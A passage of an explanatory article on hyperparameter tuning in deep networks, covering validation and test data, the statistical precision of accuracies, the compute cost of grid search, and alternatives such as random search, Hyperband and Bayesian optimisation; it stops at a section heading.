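# Hyperparameter selection in deep networks: why exhaustive tuning is rarely done, and the risks of tuning on the test set

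## Hyperparameters, validation data and test data

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Hyperparameters are the settings someone has to choose for this process, such as how big each correction is, how many examples the network sees at a time, and when to stop. A network with poorly chosen hyperparameters can learn almost nothing. Theory rarely gives the right values in advance, so researchers try several and compare the scores, which is called hyperparameter tuning. Exhaustive tuning is rare for large networks because each comparison requires a training run that takes a lot of computation. Scores are also noisy, and researchers who use them to pick settings have to be careful about which data the scores come from.

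### One small training run

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) presents a training program short enough to follow from start to finish. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for evaluation. Jordan's network has 1.97 million parameters, or weights, and computes a number for each class from a photograph. Its accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct class gets the highest number.

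The program takes a batch of 1,024 training images, runs them through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Calculus then gives the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The program moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. For a single weight $w$, leaving out some refinements, one step is

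$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g - \delta w$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient over the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The last term, weight decay, pulls each weight towards zero, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training images. Jordan uses a peak learning rate of 11.5 and a weight decay of 0.0153, so at the peak each step also shrinks every weight by about 1.5%. The training images fill 48 batches, with one step per batch. One pass through them is an epoch, and the run lasts 9.9 epochs, or 476 steps. It takes under four seconds on one data-centre graphics chip. Over 1,000 repetitions, the trained networks averaged 94.01% accuracy on the 10,000 evaluation images.

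This procedure produces the 1.97 million weights, using the values 11.5, 0.0153, 1,024 and 9.9 as inputs. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, similarly defines a hyperparameter as a variable that the learning algorithm does not select, "an outside control knob". A configuration is one complete assignment of values to the hyperparameters under study, and a trial consists of training a model with one configuration and scoring it. Jordan's code lists sixteen hyperparameters, including the widths of the layers and how far to shift the images during training. The list omits the point at which the learning rate peaks, 23% of the way through training, which is set further down in the code. Even sixteen settings allow far more configurations than anyone could try.

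The training loss is the wrong guide for choosing many hyperparameters. Weight decay limits how closely the network fits its training images, so a training procedure that set it only to minimize the training loss would tend to reduce it to zero. Bengio advises using examples from outside the training data to choose any hyperparameter that affects a model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit.

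Bengio also notes that the boundary between parameters and hyperparameters can move. Suppose someone writes a second program that runs the first with twenty learning rates and keeps the best result. The second program sets the learning rate from data, so the learning rate is a parameter of that program. Whether a number is a parameter or a hyperparameter depends on what one includes in the training procedure.

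### Borderline cases

One of the sixteen values on Jordan's list is not used in training. To classify an image, the program runs the trained network on six versions of it, some shifted by a pixel and some mirrored, and averages the outputs. Without this averaging, the same weights give a mean accuracy of 93.2% instead of 94.01%. A definition of hyperparameters that covers only settings fixed before training is therefore too narrow.

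A classifier's decision threshold is also a hyperparameter. A network that detects fraudulent payments usually outputs a probability of fraud, and the threshold determines how high that probability must be for a payment to be classified as fraudulent. The default threshold in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, is 0.5, but the library also has a tool that finds the threshold that scores best on a metric the user chooses. A payment rated 0.4 is classified as honest at a threshold of 0.5 and fraudulent at 0.3, even though the network's weights are the same. The library's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, tells users never to tune the threshold on the data used to train the classifier, which is the same advice Bengio gives about capacity.

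With language models, much of the tuning happens after training. The prompt is the text that sets the task. The sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) lists the prompt, the order of its examples and the rule for generating text alongside "other hyperparameters". Earlier work had picked prompts using large held-out sets. When the researchers used only the few examples that came with the task, the prompts they selected did barely better than random ones, which means the earlier results had depended heavily on the held-out data.

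Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example of how temperature alone can change a model's score. On a true/false test, the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly across questions, from 1/3 to 1. At temperature 1, its expected score is the average of those probabilities, 2/3. At temperature 0, it correctly answers every question where the probability exceeds 1/2, which is three quarters of them, so the same model's score rises from 67% to 75%. In practice, temperature may have no effect. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) reports a "hyperparameter search" over temperatures of 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which found no significant difference.

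Practitioners also choose between checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a beginners' tutorial, trains a small network to recognise items of clothing and measures its accuracy on held-out images after every epoch. Accuracy is 43.1% after the first epoch, 64.8% after the fifth and 70.3% after the tenth, so in this run the last checkpoint is the best. In longer runs, accuracy often fluctuates or falls towards the end, and practitioners then keep the checkpoint that scored highest, which amounts to choosing the number of training steps by score. Bengio points out that this choice takes almost no extra computation, since a long run passes through all the shorter ones. That is not quite true if the learning rate follows a schedule tied to the length of the run, as Jordan's does. The selection is also easy to overlook,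 because a trial's reported score may already be the best of several checkpoints. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, advises plotting each trial at the best validation score it reached during training.

Researchers disagree about whether to tune the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The seed typically determines the initial weights and the order in which the training examples arrive. In his lecture notes *Proper evaluation protocols*, Fleuret reports training the same classifier of handwritten digits 100 times, changing only the random initial weights. The error rate ranged from 0.82% to 1.3%, with a median of 1.0%. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that the seed is a hyperparameter like any other and that researchers should tune it on validation data, though he grants that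 nobody can explain why one seed beats another. *FewNLU* (2021), a benchmark of language-understanding methods, accepts that getting the best possible performance requires searching over seeds, but it reports averages over them.

Whether to keep the best seed or average over seeds depends on the goal. Someone who needs one good network can reasonably train ten and keep the best, but judging how good a method is should involve averaging, because the next person to use the method won't have the same lucky seed. A seed is a hyperparameter if the researcher chose it by comparing results. If it was drawn once and left alone, it only adds run-to-run noise, the variation in score when the same method runs again. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) treat the seed as a hyperparameter in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, searching over it together with the learning rate and weight decay.

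Anything that someone chooses by looking at a score acts as a hyperparameter, whatever it is called and whether the choice comes before, during or after training. Google's guide includes the network's architecture and the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) among hyperparameters. A learning rate copied from a tutorial and never compared with another is still called a hyperparameter, but nobody has used the data at hand to choose it.

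### Three sets of data

The basic setup in machine learning divides data into a training set and a test set. "Anything goes on the training set", according to a Max Planck Institute page about the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and models then compete on the test set. Tuning requires a third set, the validation set, which Fleuret notes is also called the development set.

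Suppose a researcher wants to choose among twenty learning rates for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The researcher sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation set, trains one network at each learning rate on the remaining 45,000, and chooses the network with the best validation accuracy. The researcher then runs that network once on the 10,000 test images and reports the result. The test set is useful for this final measurement because it influenced neither the weights, which were fitted to the training set, nor the choice of learning rate, which was based on the validation set.

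Fregonara and colleagues have a compact notation for this. Write $\lambda$ for a configuration and $A(\lambda, D)$ for the accuracy, on a dataset $D$, of the model trained with it. Tuning on validation data means choosing

$$\lambda^*_{\text{val}} = \arg\max_{\lambda} A(\lambda, D_{\text{val}})$$

that is, the configuration among those tried whose validation accuracy is highest. The number to report is then $A(\lambda^*_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}})$.

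People use the terms "validation set" and "test set" loosely. Jordan, like many others, calls the 10,000 CIFAR-10 evaluation images a test set in one place and a validation set in another. A dataset's label is therefore a poor guide to its role, which depends on how people used it.

When data are scarce, cross-validation divides them into, say, five parts, trains the model five times, holding out a different part for scoring each time, and averages the five scores. Bengio also mentions double cross-validation for small datasets, which repeats the tuning inside each round so that the held-out part can serve as test data.

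The reason to leave the test set alone until the end comes from basic probability. Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy, the share of examples it would get right on unlimited fresh data from the same source as the test set. Suppose the test examples are drawn at random from that source, and the researcher settled on the model before looking at them. The model then has probability $p$ of getting each example right. Its score on a particular test set may be too high or too low, but the average score over all the test sets that could have been drawn is $p$, so the score is an unbiased estimate of $p$.

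Once a test score has influenced which model a researcher reports, the choice of model depends on those particular test examples, so they are no longer a random sample with respect to that model. The best of several scores tends to be higher than the selected model's true accuracy. Validation data are meant for this kind of selection, so validation scores have the same bias. Bengio gives this as the reason for having a separate test set: data used to select hyperparameters can't also give an unbiased estimate of performance.

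### How precise an accuracy is

An unbiased score can still be a long way off. Give each test example a 1 if the model gets it right and a 0 if not. A single such result has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent results has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

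Since $p$ is unknown, we use the measured accuracy instead. For 94% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.06 / 10{,}000} \approx 0.0024$, or about 0.24 percentage points. Miller recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from roughly 93.5% to 94.5%.

This sampling error is separate from run-to-run noise. Jordan reports a typical standard deviation of 0.14 points between CIFAR-10 training runs scored on the same images. Averaging over 1,000 runs makes that variation negligible, but most of the 0.24 points remains because the 10,000 images are still only a sample.

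A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/30} \approx 0.091$, about 9 points, and a 95% interval from 32% to 68%. Tests this small are common. AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems often used to compare language models, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes. Researchers still use it, and *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. On AIME 2024, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% under three evaluation seeds, even though each score was averaged over eight attempts per question.

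More attempts at each question reduce the standard error only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to chance in the model's answers and a part due to the choice of questions. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the second part is a third of the total. Unlimited repetition would then reduce the standard error on 30 questions from 9.1 points to 5.3. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

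The 95% interval is also less reliable on small tests, because it relies on an approximation that holds for large $n$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that with 100 questions the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious at extreme scores. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better on small samples. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

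## Why trying every combination costs too much

Grid search is the simplest way to tune several hyperparameters together. Someone picks a few values for each one, trains a model with every combination, and keeps the configuration with the best validation score. For large networks, this takes far too much compute. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, each combination needs a full training run, and some runs need repeating because the scores are noisy. The best configuration also may not work for the next model.

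### Counting the combinations

With $d$ hyperparameters and $k$ values for each, a grid contains $k^d$ configurations. Six hyperparameters with five values each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ configurations. Adding a seventh raises the count to 78,125, while trying ten values for each of the original six raises it to a million.

The number of configurations in a grid is the product of the number of values listed for each hyperparameter. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) used a grid of 8 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 720 configurations on its narrowest networks. For most of the other runs, the researchers shortened the lists of learning rates and batch sizes to keep the amount of computation manageable, reducing the grid to 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 configurations.

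Tuning six hyperparameters one at a time, with five values each, takes only about 30 runs, but the best value of one hyperparameter can depend on the others. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a language model with 300 million parameters on a small, fixed collection of text. With weight decay at its customary value of 0.1, the best run used a learning rate of 0.001 and 8 passes through the text. When they tuned all three together, the best run used a weight decay of 1.6, a learning rate of 0.003 and 16 passes. Choosing the learning rate and the number of passes first could easily have missed that combination.

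### The price of one trial

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train one is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model computes its output, and in about four more operations when the program computes the gradient. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about $6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A graphics chip (GPU) that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would take $2.1 \times 10^8$ seconds, or about 58,000 GPU-hours. The grid of 15,625 configurations would take about 900 million.

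The example assumes that chips run at 40% of their peak speed, which is a little generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip as $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and assumes that developers achieve 15% to 35% of it in this kind of training. A real run was also slower than the example assumes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training phase of a 32-billion-parameter model covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips, then 35 days on 1,024. That is about 977,000 GPU-hours for roughly $1.06 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or $3.0 \times 10^{14}$ per second on each chip, including time lost to crashes and restarts. At that speed, the grid for the 7-billion-parameter model would need 1.2 billion GPU-hours.

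Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate and the original speed, one trial of the 7-billion-parameter model costs about $117,000 and the grid costs $1.8 billion. Their own model took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished version, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Repeating that 15,625 times would cost $43 billion and occupy the same 1,024 chips for about 2,400 years. They used one recipe for the expensive main phase and swept over learning rates and other hyperparameters only in the later stages, which took about 9 of the 56 days.

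The grid would cost far more for the largest models. Data charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which run to July 2026, put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million a run, the grid would cost about $1.6 trillion. By comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Faster chips haven't made the grid affordable, because developers have used them to train bigger models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

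### What developers spend on experiments

Developers spend heavily on experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers, over later twelve-month periods. These estimates have wide error bars, and the rest of the spending also covered synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so the share spent on hyperparameter tuning is unknown.

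If all of the remainder had gone to full-size trials, OpenAI could have run about nine for each final run, Z.ai seven and MiniMax three. Nine trials would cover every combination of just two hyperparameters with three values each. Much of the experimenting therefore has to happen on smaller models or in shorter runs.

### Repeated runs and answers that expire

One run per configuration may not be enough to find the best one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter model five times with the same configuration and different seeds, and the final validation loss had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.008. Suppose two configurations truly differ by $\delta$, and a researcher averages $n$ runs of each. The difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For that to be half of $\delta$, a modest standard of proof, the researcher needs

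$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a true difference of 0.01 takes about five runs of each configuration, and detecting a difference of 0.003 takes 57. Larger models may vary less between runs, and a sensible researcher would repeat only the leading configurations. Noise therefore adds less computation than the number of combinations does.

A change of model can also make the winner obsolete. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tuned four sizes of model on the same 200 million tokens and found these best settings:

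| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

When the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8 was kept at every size and only the other two settings were retuned, larger models no longer consistently had a lower loss. The best weight decay also fell as the number of training tokens increased.

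The best hyperparameter values can also change with training length. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of squared gradients, and the hyperparameter $\beta_2$ controls how far back that average reaches. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that the widely used value of 0.95 did worse than 0.999 in their longer runs.

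In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude that every change in model size or training length calls for a new learning-rate search. They trained a 155-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using a learning rate predicted from smaller runs. They could not check whether this rate was the best, because a sweep at full scale was computationally infeasible.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) swept eight hyperparameters of AdamW training and found that only four needed retuning as models and datasets grew: the learning rate, warm-up period, weight decay and batch size. With five values each, tuning only these four reduces the grid from 390,625 configurations to 625, but 625 trials of the 7-billion-parameter model would still cost about $73 million. The list is also open to dispute, because it omits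 $\beta_2$, which Semenov and colleagues advise raising for longer runs.

### Where a grid is still affordable

Jordan's CIFAR-10 program trains a network in 3.29 seconds on one chip. This is a measured time, because the $6ND$ formula doesn't suit a network that applies each weight at many positions in an image. Training all 15,625 configurations would take about 14 hours and cost less than $30 at $2 an hour. Jordan's run-to-run standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points, so by the formula above, detecting a true difference of 0.1 points takes 16 runs per configuration. Repeating the whole grid 16 times would be possible but tedious, taking nine and a half days on the same chip.

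Even for this network, trying every combination soon takes too long as hyperparameters are added. Five values for each of the sixteen hyperparameters on Jordan's list would give $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion configurations. At 3.29 seconds each, they would take roughly 16,000 years.

In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) completed a grid of exactly the size in the worked example. They studied small image classifiers built from a repeating block with six internal connections. Each connection could be any of five operations, one of which removes it, so there were 15,625 designs. They trained every design on three datasets so that other researchers could test search methods by looking up results instead of training networks. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) puts the training time per design at about 0.7 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on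 the second dataset and 4 on the third. Training every design once therefore takes about 11,000 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and 95,000 on all three. An earlier project, NAS-Bench-101, covered 423,624 designs. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), its creators trained each design three times at each of four training lengths, which makes over five million trained models.

Semenov and colleagues judged that a full grid over every hyperparameter would take too much compute for their language models, even though the largest had only 720 million parameters. They trained 2,900 models across eleven optimizers and several model sizes, using about 30,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 per model on average. A single grid of 15,625 such runs would have taken more than five times as many GPU-hours as the whole study.

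A small grid on a bigger model can be affordable if the runs are short. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) covers training an existing model further on new text. It puts the compute for nine configurations of an 8-billion-parameter model at $1.02 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about an eighth of one run in the worked example. That is roughly 7,000 GPU-hours, or $14,000.

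### What "exhaustive" can mean

A learning rate can be any positive number, so no list of learning rates is complete. An exhaustive search over continuous hyperparameters can only try every point on a grid that someone has chosen. Doubling the number of values for each of six hyperparameters makes the grid finer but multiplies the number of trials by 64. Even a fine grid can miss the best value if it covers the wrong range. A hundred values of weight decay between 0.01 and 1 would cover the customary 0.1 but miss the 3.2 that worked best for the larger models of Kim, Kotha and colleagues.

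Dong and Yang's search was exhaustive in a stricter sense, because five operations on six connections give a finite list of designs. But in their main runs they trained every design with the same initial learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and batch size of 256, so a design that needed other values would have looked worse than it was. Wen and colleagues use "exhaustive" more loosely, for a sweep that varies one hyperparameter at a time and covers only a small fraction of the full grid.

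### Running the trials in parallel

The trials in a grid don't depend on one another, so anyone with enough chips can run them all at once. The grid for the 7-billion-parameter model would take about a century on 1,024 chips and a little over a year on 100,000. Either way, it would use 900 million GPU-hours and cost $1.8 billion.

Few organisations could spare that many chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, one of its largest models, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the top of both ranges gives about 400 million GPU-hours, less than half of what the grid would need for a far smaller model. Reducing the compute needed means doing less training, for example by trying a random sample of configurations (random search) or abandoning weak trials partway through (early stopping).

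### When good enough is enough

Most people who tune a network want a good configuration and don't need proof that it is the best. Wen and colleagues predicted AdamW settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model from smaller runs, then checked them by running their one-at-a-time sweep on the large model. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the sweep found. A full grid might have found something better, but nobody has run one at that size.

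Some tuning is still worthwhile. Wen and colleagues made training up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, however, doubling the speed would save only half a run, or 29,000 GPU-hours. A search of 15,625 runs would save more compute than it used only if people reused the result in more than 31,000 similar runs, and the best settings tend to change long before that.

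The case for tuning is stronger when training text is scarce, because a developer can't make up for poor settings by training on more of it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied this case and assumed unlimited compute for the final model, but still found that a full grid search would take too much compute. Seven choices for the number of passes over the data and eight for weight decay make 56 combinations at every learning rate, and they had sixteen pairings of model size and data size to tune. Instead, they started from a best guess and changed one hyperparameter by one step at a time, keeping changes that lowered the loss, until no single step lowered it further.

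## Searching only part of the space

### Copying published settings

Most people who train a large network start from a published configuration for a similar model and tune only the learning rate and perhaps one or two other hyperparameters. Trying every combination of five values each takes 25 trials for two hyperparameters and 15,625 for six. However, the copied values come from a different model and dataset, and may not suit the new ones.

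*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), the Google guide mentioned earlier, sets out a way to decide what to tune. Each round of experiments starts with a question, and the experimenter sorts the hyperparameters into three groups to answer it. Suppose the question is whether a deeper network has a lower validation error. The number of layers is then the "scientific" hyperparameter, the one under study. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter because its best value usually depends on the depth, so a fair comparison requires tuning it separately for each depth. The activation function, a simple formula that every unit of the network applies to its input, can be a "fixed" hyperparameter. The experimenter keeps it the same throughout and accepts that the answer may hold only for that choice.

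When compute is limited, Google advises fixing a hyperparameter if the caveat this adds to the conclusions matters less than the compute needed to tune it. Tuning too many at once is also risky. In a comparison of network depths, for example, the search may miss a good learning rate for one depth and make that depth look worse than it is. Google's rule of thumb is to keep tuning the optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate, its schedule and momentum, because they interact most with other changes. If the best trial lies near the edge of the search range, the range was probably too narrow and the search needs repeating with a wider one. Google says "we don't know the optimal deep learning recipe" and expects to revise this advice, which comes mostly from experience.

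Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how badly copied hyperparameters can perform. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a late stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They varied the learning rate and $\beta$, a hyperparameter that sets the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the model's earlier behaviour. They trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model with the same nine configurations on two datasets, Dolci and UltraFeedback.

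For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the same configuration performed best on both datasets. For the models with 8 and 14 billion, the best configuration on each dataset ranked last of the nine on the other. In a wider grid for the 4-billion-parameter model, the worst configurations lowered its chat rating below what it was before this stage of training. Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and two datasets can't show how common such reversals in ranking are, but the result is a good reason to check a copied learning rate on the new data.

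### Random search

When several hyperparameters need tuning, the simplest alternative to a grid is to draw each configuration at random from the search space. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argued that random search works better than a grid because usually only a few hyperparameters matter much. If there are two hyperparameters and only the learning rate affects the score, a three-by-three grid tries three learning rates three times each, while nine random configurations try nine different learning rates. The waste grows with every hyperparameter added. A grid over six hyperparameters, with five values each, has 15,625 configurations but still tests only five learning rates.

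Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with the grid searches from an earlier study, which had used 100 trials on average to tune small neural networks on eight image datasets. With eight trials, random search over seven hyperparameters matched or beat the grids. When they enlarged the search space to nine hyperparameters, adding several ways of preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better networks than in the smaller space.

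They then fitted a statistical model to the scores to estimate how strongly each hyperparameter affected them. Only one to four of the seven mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate mattered on all of them, but the importance of the others varied. The penalty on large weights was important on some datasets and the number of units on others. A small grid designed around the important hyperparameters for one dataset would often be wrong for the next.

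A short calculation gives a useful number of trials. Each random draw has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of the search space, so the chance that 60 independent draws include at least one configuration from the best 5% is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$$

The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 60 trials give the same chance with six hyperparameters or sixteen.

This guarantee applies only within the chosen search space. If the space leaves out the good values, even its best 5% may be poor. Very good configurations may also be much rarer than one in twenty. The chance that 60 trials include one from the best 0.1% is only about 6%, and raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 trials. Even if the search tries an excellent configuration, noise in the validation scores may rank a worse one above it.

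The share of the space that counts as good also depends on how the program draws the values. If it draws learning rates evenly between 0.00001 and 0.1, 90% of them will be above 0.01. Drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale puts a quarter of the trials in each of the four tenfold ranges, which usually makes more sense for a learning rate.

Random draws also leave gaps and clusters. The *Quasi-random search* section of Google's playbook recommends using more evenly spread sequences of points in the early, exploratory phase of tuning. The benefit over plain random search is probably small. In a simulation by Bergstra and Bengio, one such sequence was a few percentage points more likely than random search to hit a target filling 1% of the space, mostly in searches of 100 to 300 trials.

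### Stopping weak trials early

Plain random search trains every configuration to the end, even those that are clearly failing. Successive halving spends less on them by giving every configuration a short run and dropping the weakest before continuing. The original version drops half at each stage, but many implementations keep only the best third. Starting with 27 random configurations, and counting a full training run as 27 units, the procedure is:

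1. Train all 27 configurations for 1 unit and keep the 9 with the best validation scores.
2. Train those 9 for 3 units and keep the best 3.
3. Train those 3 for 9 units and keep the best one.
4. Train that one for the full 27 units.

Each stage uses 27 units, for a total of 108. Training all 27 configurations in full would use 729. If the remaining configurations can continue from their saved weights instead of starting again, the total falls from 108 to 81. This isn't always possible, because many learning-rate schedules depend on the length of the run.

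Successive halving can discard good configurations that start slowly. Suppose one with a low learning rate has an accuracy of 40% after 1 unit and ranks fifteenth of the 27. With full training it would reach 94%, while all the others would level off at 92% or below. Successive halving drops it at the first cut, after less than 4% of a full run, so its final accuracy is never measured. Strong weight decay or a long warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, can also make a good configuration look weak early on.

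How much this matters depends on how soon the ranking settles. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of DPO configurations about 30% of the way through training with the final one, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.90 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Rankings could also change suddenly. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat scores rose from 0.08 at about 20% of training to 0.72 at 30%, so dropping configurations at the earlier point would have been little better than choosing at random.

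Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, dealt with this uncertainty by running successive halving several times, with different trade-offs between the number of configurations and the length of the first stage. They call each run a bracket. With a maximum of 27 units per configuration, their formula gives four brackets:

| Bracket | Trained for 1 unit | 3 units | 9 units | 27 units | Total cost |
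|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 108 |
| Second | – | 12 | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| Third | – | – | 6 | 2 | 108 |
| Fourth | – | – | – | 4 | 108 |

Each bracket draws new configurations, so the search tries 49 in total and uses 423 units. Training all 49 in full would take 1,323 units. The fourth bracket is plain random search, so a slow starter drawn there trains to the end, but one drawn in the first bracket is still likely to be dropped early. Hyperband therefore improves the odds of finding a good slow starter, but it uses about four times as many units as the first bracket alone.

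Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on a small image classifier with eight hyperparameters, giving each method a budget equal to 50 full training runs. On three datasets, including CIFAR-10, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search. On CIFAR-10, repeating only the bracket that stops poor configurations most aggressively worked even better, which suggests that poor configurations of that network could be identified early in training.

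Early scores from partial evaluations can also be misleading. *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026) compared eight search methods for tuning a program that follows people through videos. Two of the methods used Hyperband's rule for dropping candidates, with early scores that came from a subset of the video scenes rather than a short training run. These two needed less computation than their counterparts that scored every candidate in full, but they had the lowest scores of the eight.

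### Learning from earlier trials

Hyperband uses early scores to decide which trials to continue, but it still draws new configurations at random, which *DEHB* (2021) gives as the reason it can fall behind other methods in long searches. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next configuration. After a few initial trials, the program fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks a configuration with a high predicted score, or one uncertain enough that it might be very good. After training that configuration, it adds the result to the data and fits the model again. Since each choice depends on earlier results, the trials can't all run at once as they can in a grid or random search. The standard version also trains every chosen configuration to the end, which *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian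 Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) describes as impractical for deep networks when each run may take several days. Google recommends Bayesian optimisation for the last phase of tuning, after exploration has narrowed the search space.

The measured gains over random search vary a lot. Bergstra's *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* found random search unreliable for deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with many hyperparameters, and got significantly better results with methods that learned from earlier trials. But Li and colleagues found that standard Bayesian methods did not consistently beat a random search with twice the budget, although a version that also stopped weak trials early did.

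Mahadik and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on DPO. They fitted smooth surfaces to the results of their training runs and ran five search methods on those surfaces, 25 times each. With a budget of roughly two full runs, no method did detectably better than random search, because the budget usually ran out before the other methods could make use of earlier results. With eight times that budget, one adaptive method, CQR, beat random search on all four kinds of surface. Its average gain was between 0.08 and 0.16, on a scale where 1 is about one standard deviation of a benchmark's scores across configurations. The adaptive methods as a group had the largest advantage on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models and almost none at 1.7 billion, although CQR's own result at 14 billion was inconclusive. These gains are modest and depend on how well the fitted surfaces match real training.

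Language models can also run the search by reading earlier results and proposing the next trial. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested this on the training of a small language model with a fixed compute budget. When all methods searched the same fixed space, classical algorithms consistently beat the language-model agents, which had trouble keeping track of the state of the search. Avoiding configurations that ran out of memory mattered more than trying a wide variety. The best results came from a hybrid in which a classical algorithm shared its running estimates with a language model. A language model of only 0.8 billion parameters was enough for the hybrid to outperform the other methods. The experiments date from March 2026, so newer agents may do better.

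### Diminishing returns

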